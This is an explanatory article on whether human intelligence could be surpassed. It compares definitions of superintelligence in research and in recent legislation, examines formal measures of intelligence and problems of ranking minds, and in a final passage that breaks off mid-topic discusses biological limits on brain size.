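# Is human intelligence the most advanced possible? Advanced intelligence and how it differs from artificial intelligence

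## What is advanced intelligence, and how does it differ from artificial intelligence?

An advanced intelligence is any mind or system whose general cognitive ability is far beyond that of the ablest humans, whatever it is made of and however it arose. It could be a machine, a person with an altered genome or a creature that evolved on another planet. Artificial intelligence (AI) means machines that people build to do tasks that require intelligence, at any level of ability from trivial to superhuman. "Advanced" therefore describes level of ability and "artificial" describes origin, and a thing can have either property without the other. Whether humans are the most intelligent beings possible is a question about level. Discussions of it often turn to computers because they are the candidate most people have in mind, but the question would make sense even if computers didn't exist.

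"Advanced intelligence" is not a settled term. The usual word is "superintelligence", and most people who use it now mean a machine. Lawmakers may use "advanced" differently. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, defines an "advanced artificial intelligence system" as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetical operations. That threshold measures computing effort, which doesn't determine how intelligent a system is, because some systems use computation more efficiently than others.

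### Intelligence as the ability to achieve goals

Comparing the intelligence of two minds requires a definition of intelligence. A common working definition, which goes back to the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. This definition appears in *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016), an essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing large-scale suffering.

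This definition judges intelligence by whether a mind achieves its goals, so the mind does not have to be conscious, think in words, or work like a human one. The definition also requires success in a wide range of environments. A chess program that beats the best human players but cannot drive a car therefore has very little intelligence in this sense.

In everyday speech, "intelligence" often means quick thinking or a high test score. The Center on Long-Term Risk also counts rationality as part of intelligence. Someone who does well on an IQ test but is overconfident, seeks only evidence for one side, or cannot stick to a plan is less intelligent to the extent that these faults keep them from achieving their goals. A mind with no more raw brainpower than a good scientist might therefore be much more intelligent than any living scientist, simply because it lacked these faults.

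The definition does not specify how much weight each environment should get, and minds that are good at different things may not fit into a single ranking. This problem is worst when the differences between minds are small. Humans achieve more than chimpanzees in so many environments that few weightings would reverse their order, and "far beyond" refers to a gap of roughly that kind.

### Ultraintelligent machines and superintelligence

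In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow, which would leave human intelligence far behind. This explosion is a prediction and not part of the definition, since a machine could meet the definition without ever using its abilities. Much of the later discussion derives from Good's definition, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* opens with the passage.

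In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom dropped the requirement that a superintelligence be a machine. He defined it as an intellect far ahead of even the ablest people in practically every field, and he counted wisdom, skill with other people and creativity in science among those fields. This excludes a system that only calculates well. A superintelligence could be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and it may or may not be conscious. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives nearly the same definition, an intellect that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains of interest.

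Under either wording, an enhanced person or an extraterrestrial could qualify as easily as a computer, so superintelligence in Bostrom's sense and advanced intelligence mean nearly the same thing. Usage has since changed, and newspapers in 2026 almost always use "superintelligence" to mean a computer system, which is why a term that doesn't imply a machine is useful.

In the 2014 book Bostrom also distinguished three forms of superintelligence, and *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book from the same year, gives a compact account of them:

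- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that work together, and it improves when it gains members or organises them better.
- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, much as humans do things that no other animal can. It need not be quicker at anything people already do well.

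The guide compares them to ways of being a better baker, who might bake a cake faster, bake more cakes or bake better cakes.

Each form suits different work. A person working at ten times normal speed would find a single fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, but ten ordinary people searching side by side would be only a little quicker than one. The ten do much better on a job that can be divided, such as reading ten long reports. Bostrom argues that any one of the forms could eventually create the others, and so do everything they can do.

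Even if Bostrom is right about the long run, the distinction matters to whether human intelligence is the most advanced possible. Someone can accept that a machine might think a million times faster than a person and still hold that a patient enough person could have had any thought the machine has. This position denies only quality superintelligence, so facts about processor speed don't count against it.

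### Origin and level together

Crossing origin with level gives four cells.

| | Not far beyond the ablest humans | Far beyond the ablest humans |
|---|---|---|
| **Artificial** | A spam filter | An ultraintelligent machine; today's strongest AI models, but only in some fields |
| **Not artificial** | An ordinary person | A genetically enhanced person, if the enhancement went far enough; an extraterrestrial from a much abler species |

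Today's strongest models are hard to classify because they outdo the best people in some fields but still fail at some things that most people find easy. Bostrom's standard requires superiority in practically every field, so these models belong in the left-hand column for now. A looser standard could put them in the right-hand column, and some legal definitions are much looser.

Two mistakes become easier to see with the table in view. One is to conclude from the blunders of a particular machine that intelligence can go no higher than ours. The blunders are evidence about that machine. The other is to think that an argument against machine intelligence settles the matter. Suppose somebody proved that no computer could ever outthink a person. The lower right-hand cell would be untouched, because evolution elsewhere, or genetic change here, might still produce a far abler mind. (How likely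 people are to meet an extraterrestrial one is a separate matter.)

Level is vague at the edges, but origin is harder to classify. A genetically enhanced person stays in the bottom row because their mind belongs to a human being who had a childhood, and nobody built it to do a task. In ordinary English, one might still call their intelligence artificial because technology enhanced it. Bostrom's cultured brain tissue is the reverse case, since the material is living but people assembled it for a purpose. It goes in the top row if "machine" can include living tissue.

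A whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular brain detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour, is harder to classify. People would have built the computer and the simulation, but the way of thinking would have come from evolution and one person's life, and the engineers might copy it without understanding much of it. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes AI as machines designed with the ability to pursue tasks or goals, but nobody designed that ability in an emulation. The essay avoids this problem by using "AI" to cover any outgrowth of information technology. That is reasonable for readers who mainly care what such systems will do. For a question about the limits of human minds, however, it obscures the fact that an emulation is a human mind in every respect except what it runs on.

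Emulations also show how the level of intelligence can change while the quality of thought stays the same. A new emulation would be exactly as able as the person it copied. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines a hundred copies of the most productive AI scientists working as one team, running fast enough to do years of research in weeks or days, and returning to a rested state whenever they tire. The team might be far more capable than any human team through speed and numbers alone, even though no copy has become cleverer.

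Implants make it hard to say where a person's mind ends. A person with a chip that stores telephone numbers is plainly a person. If the chip did almost all of the reasoning and the person only spoke the answers, most observers would say that an AI was speaking through a person. No sharp line separates the two cases. A rough test is to remove the device and see how much ability is left, but the result is a matter of degree, and the same test applies to someone using a laptop. It is often easier to assess the intelligence of the person and device together and accept that its origin is mixed.

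### Groups, and whether superintelligence is already here

If a person with a laptop can count as one system, perhaps ten thousand people with ten thousand laptops can too. E. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, holds that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in groups of people. Harvard's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* reports a talk he gave on 19 November 2025 at the university's Berkman Klein Center, where he argued that corporations, democracies, religions and cultures all have capabilities that individual humans lack. He suggested thinking of superintelligence in terms of James Lovelock's Gaia hypothesis, which treats living things and their environment as one self-regulating system. In this view, AI is another way to map and extend the relationships among people. Weyl argued that when engineers separate AI from people, they make it less useful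 and also dangerous, because it loses the feedback that would keep it stable.

Weyl's examples are about information. Under the Kaizen system in Japanese factories after the Second World War, workers received selected facts about the whole production process and their place in it, which made them better at improving their own step. He also put great weight on common knowledge, which a group has when everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In "The Emperor's New Clothes," every onlooker can see that the emperor is naked, but the crowd can act on that fact only after a child laughs in public.

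Part of this is clearly correct, since companies routinely design, finance and build airliners, which no individual could do. Whether that makes a company superintelligent depends on what intelligence is, and Weyl does not use the goal-based definition. In the discussion after the talk, he said that it matters more for a system to monitor its own functioning, and to respond to new information by an internal logic, than to complete a task as a human would. A well-run firm meets that standard, but so does a healthy body when it holds its temperature steady, and people don't usually call that an intellectual feat. Self-regulation may well be a kind of intelligence, but Weyl needs a further argument to show that it makes a company superintelligent.

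In 1998, Bostrom rejected the idea that companies and the scientific community are superintelligences, partly because they are not intellects. That reason nearly settles the question by definition, and his later category of collective superintelligence includes groups. His better reason was that such bodies do much worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, he pointed out that you cannot hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". His definition requires superiority in practically every field, and existing organisations have it only in some.

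It is fairly clear why organisations fall short. An organisation's thinking consists of its members' thinking and the messages they exchange, so its members limit it. *Superintelligence 5* lists three drawbacks: the work has to divide into parts, communication takes effort, and no part of the group runs faster than a person. The guide gives the example of a thief who takes chewing gum from a branch of Target, the American retailer. An employee can react at once, but only with one person's speed and intelligence. The company can add only procedures that its staff worked out months or years before. In Weyl's own account of Kaizen, managers likewise had to bet on which facts to pass on, because nobody can teach every line worker everything that goes into a car.

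Groups of people can partly overcome this limit. They can divide a long argument so that no member has to know all of it, and members with different training catch each other's mistakes. But a group cannot make a single step of insight that is beyond every member. Whether such steps exist is disputed.

Readers of the guide disagreed about how much ability each extra member adds to a group. The commenter PhilGoetz, working from four lists of significant advances, estimated that advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude (factors of ten) between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientists rose by about as much, so total output stayed roughly flat. PhilGoetz attributed the fall to how science is organised, since a field has limited attention and most papers go unread. Others replied that the easy discoveries were made first. One, who had worked on graphene, a one-atom-thick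 form of carbon, said that simple early experiments gave way within a few years to extremely delicate ones. If discoveries did get harder, the figures could be the same even if science as a whole had become far more capable. The figures, which are one commenter's own count, therefore do not show that large groups are weak, but they make it hard to assume that a group's intellectual output grows in proportion to its size.

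All of this concerns groups of humans. Software could share memories directly, have the same goals in every copy and run faster than any brain. The reply to Weyl therefore holds for corporations, but we can't assume it holds for a large organisation of machines. Weyl's argument is still useful even if the label is wrong. Human achievement is mostly the achievement of groups, so a test that compares a challenger with one unaided person is an easy one.

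### Where public documents put the line

The meaning of "superintelligence" has become a practical matter because people have proposed banning its development. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, released its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that this will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. More than 71,000 people have signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the American political figures Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. The definition of superintelligence appears in a context note above the sentence that calls for the prohibition.

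Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced their bill three weeks earlier. It would set up a federal testing programme, and it defines "artificial intelligence" and "artificial superintelligence" separately. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further and proposed an outright ban on artificial superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the sponsors' own summary, describes penalties of up to 20 years in prison for violators.

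| | Margin over humans | Breadth | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Far above any person | All intellectual activities | Must be a machine |
| Bostrom | Much smarter than the best brains | Practically every field | None |
| Future of Life Institute | Significantly better than all humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks | None, though the context is AI companies |
| U.S. Senate | Matches or exceeds humans | Most domains or tasks | Must also work autonomously for long stretches, and have the potential to modify itself in ways that could escape control |
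| Sanders and Casar | Matches or exceeds humans | A broad range of domains or tasks | None; the ability to disempower humanity is enough by itself |

The two bills set a far lower bar than the researchers do. A machine that only equalled people could count, and neither definition specifies which people. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) notes that "superintelligence" generally refers to something beyond even "artificial general intelligence", the usual name for a machine that equals human reasoning. The obvious motive for the low bar is that a ban would come late if it took effect only once a machine was far beyond its regulators.

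Hawley and Blumenthal also define superintelligence partly by how dangerous a system is. Their bill would include a system no better than a competent person if it could act by itself and change itself, but exclude one that answered any question better than any human if it could do neither. That may be sensible for a law about control, but it makes the definition a poor guide to how intelligent a system is.

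Sanders and Casar would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen objects that the bill would outlaw products now in use, because its sponsors say today's models already automate research to build smarter AI. The objection looks right given the bill's wording. The category has widened from "far beyond the best human minds" to "match or exceed" and then to "could lead to", and it now includes ordinary commercial software.

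Other official texts do not specify a level of intelligence. The Office of Representative Obernolte's *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft for the House of Representatives, defines AI to include techniques designed to approximate a cognitive task, so a spam filter would qualify. The definition covers origin and kind, which is all that a definition of AI has to cover.

President Trump, by contrast, has merged the terms. Sophia Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reported on 29 September 2026 that an order had made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred name for AI. Trump's stated reason, according to Roll Call, was that "artificial" makes it sound fake. Ana-Maria Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, noted the next day that the order gave the president's science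 adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. By early December some agencies were still writing "AI", and Lauren Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quoted Trump as saying, "It's not artificial, it's super." These systems are artificial whether or not they are super. The order's term covers even a government spam filter, so officials have lost the ordinary word for something far beyond human ability.

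The Future of Life Institute's wording has a subtler problem. "Outperform all humans" could mean outperforming each human individually or outperforming all of them together, which are very different achievements.

### Three versions of the human-maximum claim

The same ambiguity affects the human-maximum claim, which says that no possible mind could be much more intelligent than humans. "Humans" can mean at least three things here, and an argument that refutes the claim in one sense may not refute it in another.

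The *living-human version* is the claim that no mind could be much more intelligent than the ablest people now alive. It is the boldest version and the easiest to attack. The ablest living people are whoever happened to be born in the past century, and it would be strange if the limit on all possible minds lay exactly there. The Center on Long-Term Risk brings up John von Neumann, who founded game theory as a branch of mathematics and made several other contributions of similar importance, with a brain nowhere near twice the normal size. He died in 1957, so if nobody alive today quite matches him, living people already fall short of what is possible. A defender can reply that the shortfall is small and that the claim rules out only a large one.

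The *possible-human version* takes as its standard the most intelligent human who could ever exist, with the luckiest genes and upbringing and perhaps some medical enhancement. Its defender can accept that enhanced people might one day be far more intelligent than anyone now living, but denies that any machine or extraterrestrial could be much more intelligent than the best possible human. An opponent has to estimate roughly how intelligent a human could become and then find something well above that level.

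The *civilisation version* is that no mind could do much better than humanity working together with its tools. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a narrower version, that a machine could be at most as capable as an intelligent human with computer tools, and rejects it because intelligence has no "absolute" threshold that humans have crossed. The full version is harder to refute because the comparison is with some eight billion people and all their libraries and laboratories.

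The civilisation version needs two restrictions to be definite. First, the tools must leave the general thinking to people, as a telescope or a calculator does. If they included AI systems of unlimited power, any machine would count as one of humanity's tools, so no machine could surpass humanity with its tools and the claim would be true by definition. Second, the claim needs a time limit. Without one, it would not be refuted by a machine that did in an afternoon what humanity could do in a thousand years, even though that machine would be an overwhelming intellect by any practical measure. Only a quality superintelligence would be a counterexample if humanity had unlimited time.

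The living-human version implies the other two. If nothing could much exceed the ablest people alive, then nothing could much exceed the best possible human, or a civilisation that includes the ablest people alive. But neither of the other two implies the living-human version. A genetically altered child who grew up to far outthink every Nobel laureate would refute the living-human version but not the possible-human version. A machine that outdid any possible individual human might still be less capable than eight billion people who had divided up the work.

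## Can different minds be ranked as more or less intelligent?

All three versions of the human-maximum claim contain the words "much more intelligent", which make sense only if minds have some order from less to more intelligent. Several writers deny that such an order exists. If there is no order at all, it is meaningless either to assert or to deny that a mind could be far more intelligent than ours.

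### The linear model and its critics

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) call the usual picture the linear model. It places every intelligent being, at least roughly, on a single scale, with chess programs below humans and superintelligence above them. The model ranks beings but doesn't describe how fast intelligence grows. Still, anyone who graphs an intelligence explosion assumes the model, because the graph needs a vertical axis for intelligence.

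Human test results give the model some support. People who do well at one kind of mental task tend to do well at others, and the psychologist Charles Spearman called this correlation the g factor, for "general intelligence". Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that a correlation found in one species need not hold in another kind of mind. Language models now score above the human average on IQ tests, but those scores alone don't show that they can do whatever a person with the same score can do.

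The two philosophers also bring three charges against "human-level" as a mark on the scale:

- It shifts. Mastery of chess once seemed a pinnacle of human intellect, and people stopped counting it once machines achieved it.
- It is vague. To place a system with a vast memory and poor eyesight, somebody has to sort tasks into types, decide how much each type matters and combine the scores. If Model X puts the system at 3.56, some equally plausible Model Y will put it somewhere very different.
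- It is arguably unprincipled, because it treats one species' pattern of strengths as the standard. Humans learn languages easily but have small working memories and reason badly about abstract propositions.

Vagueness is the serious objection, because the weights given to different abilities are arbitrary whichever reference point one picks. People could fix the shifting standards by writing down one standard and keeping to it, and a question about whether anything exceeds humans has to use humans as its reference point.

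Chilson and Schwitzgebel propose calling an intelligence "familiar" to the degree that it resembles ours and "strange" to the degree that it differs. They expect AI to stay strange, with superhuman ability in some fields, subhuman ability in others, and odd mistakes even where it is strong. For example, researchers can make an image-recognition program mislabel a photograph by altering it in ways no person would notice. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare this to an optical illusion, which fools people without showing that people lack general intelligence, though some critics take it as proof that such programs understand nothing.

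They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider, who uses the term "savant systems" for AI that is superhuman in some respects and falls well short of ordinary adults in others. Schneider warns that people waiting for a machine that behaves just like a human, as a sign that superintelligence is near, may never see one. A savant system would have to become worse at many things to behave that way.

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, an article for WIRED, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) goes further and calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. He asks the reader to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot, a squirrel and a blue whale. Nobody has evidence for any such ranking. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it also has abilities that are weak compared to ours. Kelly thinks the ladder of intelligence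 is a relic of the ladder of evolution, which biologists have abandoned because every living species has been evolving for equally long.

Kelly predicts that machines will exceed us in many dimensions but that "no one entity will do all we do better". He bases this on the engineering rule that a designer cannot optimise everything at once, so a general-purpose mind will always lose to specialists. The rule holds when resources are fixed, but a designer with more resources can often improve every part together. And a generalist that lost to the best specialist in every field might still beat people in every field, because people lose to the specialists too.

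Kelly argues in his article that intelligence has no single dimension, but he then sets the problem aside and asks what evidence there is that humans aren't already at the maximum. The question is fair only for someone who thinks minds can be ranked by intelligence, which makes it awkward after his earlier argument.

These arguments make a good case that no single number captures intelligence, but they don't show that all comparisons fail. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves grant that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrower than humans "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". We can make that comparison without agreeing on which metric is right.

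### The Legg-Hutter measure

*Universal Intelligence* (2007) is the most ambitious attempt to measure intelligence with a single number. In it, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter turned their goal-based definition of intelligence into a formula that includes every task a computer could set, so they did not have to choose the tasks themselves. An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that returns an observation and a numerical reward after each action. In one example, the environment tosses two coins, the agent guesses how many will land heads, and a correct guess earns a dollar. Always guessing one head is the best strategy if the coins are fair, but an agent that learns from the results will do better if they are biased.

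The intelligence of an agent π is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

- **Υ(π)**, the Greek capital upsilon, is the agent's score, which lies between 0 and 1.
- **E** is the set of all environments whose behaviour a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ.
- **K(μ)** is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on some particular idealised computer, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine.
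- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight of the environment. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and each further bit halves the weight.

The weights express Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but IQ tests count 10 as correct because the rule behind it is simpler.

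The sum rewards breadth. Suppose there were only three environments, two easy ones of 2 and 3 bits and chess at 10 bits (the real figure for chess would be far larger). A perfect chess program that earned nothing elsewhere would score 1/1,024, or about 0.001. A crude learner that earned half the reward in each easy environment and nothing at chess would score 0.5 × (1/4 + 1/8), or about 0.19. Legg and Hutter therefore rank Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, below a very basic learning program. AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every possible environment before each move, ranks highest. No computer could run it, because no program can calculate K in general. Legg and Hutter did not know where humans would rank, but suspected they might not score very high, since much of the brain is specialised for the human senses.

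Legg and Hutter conceded that changing the reference machine can reorder the agents. The change alters the length of every shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits, but each bit of difference halves or doubles a weight. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much the Legg-Hutter measure of intelligence depends on the choice of reference machine. For any rule of behaviour that a computer could follow, even "do nothing", there is a reference machine on which a very short program describes a world that treats agents normally while they keep to the rule and gives them zero reward forever once they break it. Because the measure favours worlds with short programs, that world receives nearly all of the weight, and "do nothing" can come as close as one likes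 to the highest possible score. By a similar construction, the theoretical agent AIXI can come as close as one likes to the lowest. Leike and Hutter conclude that the ranking is "entirely subjective", even though Hutter helped to invent the measure.

Such machines may seem contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that people should regard them as unnatural, but nobody has managed to define a natural one. Requiring the machine to be easy to simulate on some standard computer doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to choose the standard computer. The results in practice are more encouraging. For *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Joel Veness drew random programs from one simple machine and used them as tests. The agents they expected to be more intelligent scored higher, and small changes to the machine made no qualitative difference. This is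 only limited evidence, though, because they tried just one basic design.

In *Artificiality's First Exam*, José Hernández-Orallo (2026) proposes a different remedy, using a language model as the reference machine. The test asks the taker to continue sequences such as H, H, L, B, B, C, the initials of the chemical elements in order. An item's difficulty is the fewest bits needed to encode a hint that lets the reference model continue the sequence, plus an allowance for how long the model has to work. Because the model has absorbed human culture, the hint "the kings and queens of England" takes few bits to encode, whereas on a bare mathematical machine the list would be almost indistinguishable from noise. Hernández-Orallo gave the test to twelve language models, and success fell steadily as difficulty rose (a rank correlation of −0.79).

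He repeated the analysis with three small reference models, and the choice made a large difference to the scores. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model he tested, dropped to a one-in-three success rate at 190 bits with one reference model, 178 with another and a projected 283 with the weakest. It still came first every time, and the same two small models always came last, far behind the rest. In the middle, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite changed places. Part of the variation arises because each reference model could certify only some of the items. Even so, only models with similar scores switched order, which is what one would expect if the ranking is real but imprecise.

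### The no-free-lunch theorem

A more radical objection comes from a theorem that the computer scientist David Wolpert proved in 1996. Suppose a learner has seen the answers to some yes-or-no questions and must guess the answer to a new one. For every possible list of answers in which the new answer is "yes", there is another list that is identical except that the new answer is "no". If all lists are equally likely, the learner will be right half the time however it guesses. Averaged over every possible problem, even a brilliant learner therefore does no better than guessing at random. Some people have concluded that general intelligence is impossible.

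The proof is correct, but it averages over worlds that hardly resemble ours. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) point out that almost all the equally likely lists are noise. The chance that a random string can be shortened by even 21 bits is at most about one in a million, whereas real data can be compressed a great deal. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, rearranged them into the shape of images and fed them to networks designed for computer vision. The networks still learned, although the tables had none of a picture's spatial structure. This suggests that very different real problems share a kind of simplicity that one learner can exploit.

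A closely related theorem covers search problems, where the task is to find the best of many options. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, by Igel and Toussaint, shows that all search methods perform equally well on average over a set of equally likely problems only if shuffling the values among the options in any problem always produces another problem in the set. For a hiker looking for the highest point in a landscape, this would mean that a mountain range was no more likely than the same heights scattered at random. Such sets are a negligible share of all possible sets, and Igel and Toussaint think problems that arise in practice are unlikely to form one.

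The theorem does not apply to Legg and Hutter's account because they do not weight all environments equally. The objection still supports a more modest claim. Doing well in an orderly world means failing in disorderly ones, so "more intelligent" always means more intelligent in some range of worlds. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make the same point by noting that almost any human plan would fail in the middle of a star.

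### How far apart are two minds?

The human-maximum claim is that nothing could be *much* more intelligent than humans. Even if everyone agreed on how to rank minds by intelligence, this claim would also require a way to measure the gaps between them. Toby Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a paper on the mathematics of self-improving AI, that an agreed ranking does not provide one.

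Ord's example is chess. Elo ratings, which rank chess players, are the logarithm of an underlying quantity called strength. If one player has three times the strength of another, the odds of the stronger player winning are three to one. The logarithm is scaled so that a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Suppose a program gains 100 Elo points every year. Its rating rises linearly, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, multiplying by about 1.8 each year and by 100 in eight years. Both descriptions fit the same games, and Ord sees no clear reason to prefer either.

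Reliability behaves the same way. If a machine goes from one error in a hundred tasks to one in ten thousand, its success rate rises only from 99% to 99.99%, but the average number of tasks between errors grows a hundredfold. If it stopped making errors altogether, its success rate would reach 100%, while the number of tasks between errors would become infinite.

The Legg-Hutter measure has a severe form of this problem. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that almost all environments take more than 100 bits to describe, yet those of 100 bits or fewer determine nearly the whole score. Two minds that both mastered the simple environments would have almost equal scores even if one could do vastly more in the complex ones. Hernández-Orallo's scale does not bunch difficult problems together like this, and it has a true zero. But its bits are logarithms of search effort, so a ten-bit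 lead also means about a thousand times as much search effort, and Ord's question about Elo applies here too.

Researchers disagree even about what to measure. Ord cites the AI researcher François Chollet, who judges a mind by how efficiently it learns new abilities from its data and other inputs. Legg and Hutter leave the resources a mind uses out of their definition of intelligence. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would use its smaller brain as a reason to call it more intelligent than the person.

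It is more sensible to describe a gap in intelligence by its effects than to call one mind "ten times as intelligent" as another. These effects include how often one mind beats the other, how long each takes, how many errors each makes, and which problems only one of them solves. Such comparisons are enough to describe a mind as far beyond the most capable humans, since nobody needs a number to see the gap between humans and chimpanzees.

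### Ranking without weights

The main reply to the critics is that some comparisons need no weights. Here are three imaginary minds with scores out of 100 on four tasks.

| | Mathematics | Making sense of a cluttered scene | Planning a project | Judging what people want |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Person** | 50 | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| **Savant** | 95 | 30 | 70 | 40 |
| **All-rounder** | 80 | 75 | 65 | 70 |

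The All-rounder beats the Person by 30, 15, 15 and 10 points. Its overall lead is a weighted average of those four gaps, so it lies between 10 and 30 points for any weights that add up to one, as long as none is negative. Model X and Model Y may give different leads, but neither can put the Person ahead. Changing the scale can't do so either, because the All-rounder would still have the higher mathematics score if both scores were replaced with their logarithms or squares. Ord's problem therefore affects only the size of the lead.

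Mathematicians call this a partial ordering, since it ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. A partial ordering is enough to show that a mind could be more intelligent than humans, even without ranking every animal on a single scale.

A strict partial ordering is also very demanding, because one mind must do at least as well as another at every task to rank above it. People are worse than squirrels at finding acorns, so the strict rule does not place humans above squirrels. Most people would regard that as a fault in the rule. A looser approach is to work out how uneven the task weights must be to reverse a ranking. Compare the All-rounder with the Savant, which is better at mathematics and planning. If the other three tasks share the remaining weight equally, the Savant comes out ahead only when mathematics counts for more than about 61% of the total. A squirrel would rank above a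 person only if finding acorns carried nearly all the weight. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence is similarly loose, since it requires superiority in virtually all domains of interest rather than in every one. Unlike the strict rule, the looser approach requires some judgement about which weights are reasonable, and the 61% figure would change if the scores were on another scale.

It doesn't help rank the Savant and the Person. With equal weights, the Savant averages 58.75 and the Person 55. If scenes and people count for 40% each and the other two tasks for 10% each, the Person averages 58 and the Savant 44.5. Neither set of weights is unreasonable. Today's strongest AI models are in much the same position as the Savant.

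Counting wins instead of adding up scores doesn't settle whether the Savant or the Person ranks higher, since each wins two tasks. With more minds, counting wins can produce a circle. Suppose that one task ranks three minds A, B, C from best to worst, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Then A beats B on two of the three tasks, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. The Marquis de Condorcet described this circle among voters in 1785, and *Beyond Arrow* (2026) examines it as a problem for people who rank AI models by several tests. A theorem that the economist Amartya Sen published in 1966 rules out circles when the separate rankings have enough structure in common, but rankings of strange intelligences may not.

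When two minds are each better at different tasks, there may be no fact about which is more intelligent. This matters less if such minds can work together. A system that passed each task to whichever specialist did it best would match its best member on every separate task, so a team of savants with different weaknesses could outrank a person even if no member could do so alone. Kelly accepts that machines as a class already beat the physical achievements of any individual human, so his prediction about "no one entity" depends on what counts as one entity. Some work, such as running a hospital in an emergency, needs several abilities at once and is harder to divide among specialists.

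If minds can only be partially ordered, the claim that human intelligence is the maximum could mean either that humans outrank every other mind or only that no mind outranks them. Many minds can meet the second condition at once if they are good at different things. Leike and Hutter proved an extreme version of this. If the list of tasks includes every environment a computer could simulate, no agent outranks any other, because for each agent some environment rewards exactly what it does and penalizes anything else. On that list, nothing could be more intelligent than a human, but the same is true of a squirrel. The claim about humans is only worth arguing about for a narrower list, such as the tasks people care about doing well.

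## Is the human brain near a biological limit?

An adult human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and contains about 86 billion neurons. Over roughly the past three million years, our ancestors' braincases tripled in volume, from about 450 to 1,350 millilitres, according to *Messing with the mind*, a 2014 paper on brain augmentation. Their bodies grew too, so some of the extra brain tissue may not have been used for thinking. Some neuroscientists believe this growth can't go much further, because nearly every change that would improve a brain in one way makes it worse in another. If they are right, the claim that human intelligence is the most advanced possible has a physical basis, at least for creatures with brains.

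The science writer Douglas Fox explains this view for general readers in Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*. The neuroscientist Michel Hofman quantifies it in *Evolution of the human brain* (2014) and argues that humans have nearly reached the limits of biological intelligence.

### Wiring and signal speed

A neuron sends its signals down a fibre called an axon. If every unit in a brain had its own fibre to every other unit, ten units would need 90 fibres and twenty would need 380, so doubling the units would more than quadruple the wiring. Real brains use far fewer fibres. Hofman estimates that each cluster of neurons in the human cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, connects directly to about a thousand others, which lets a signal travel from one cluster to another in about two steps.

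Even so, the wiring grows faster than the parts it connects. A person has about three times as many of these clusters as a rhesus monkey but six times as many insulated long-distance axons. These axons make up the brain's white matter, which fills 9% of a pygmy marmoset's brain and about 35% of a human's. In Hofman's model, white matter would fill about half of a 3,000-cubic-centimetre primate brain.

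Signals in a larger brain also have further to travel. Thicker axons carry signals faster, but Fox reports that doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and speeds up its signals by only about 40%. Thicker axons also take up more space. The two halves of the brain communicate through a bundle of axons called the corpus callosum. If that bundle grew enough to keep a larger brain as fast and as well connected as a smaller one, it would push the halves so far apart that the benefit would disappear.

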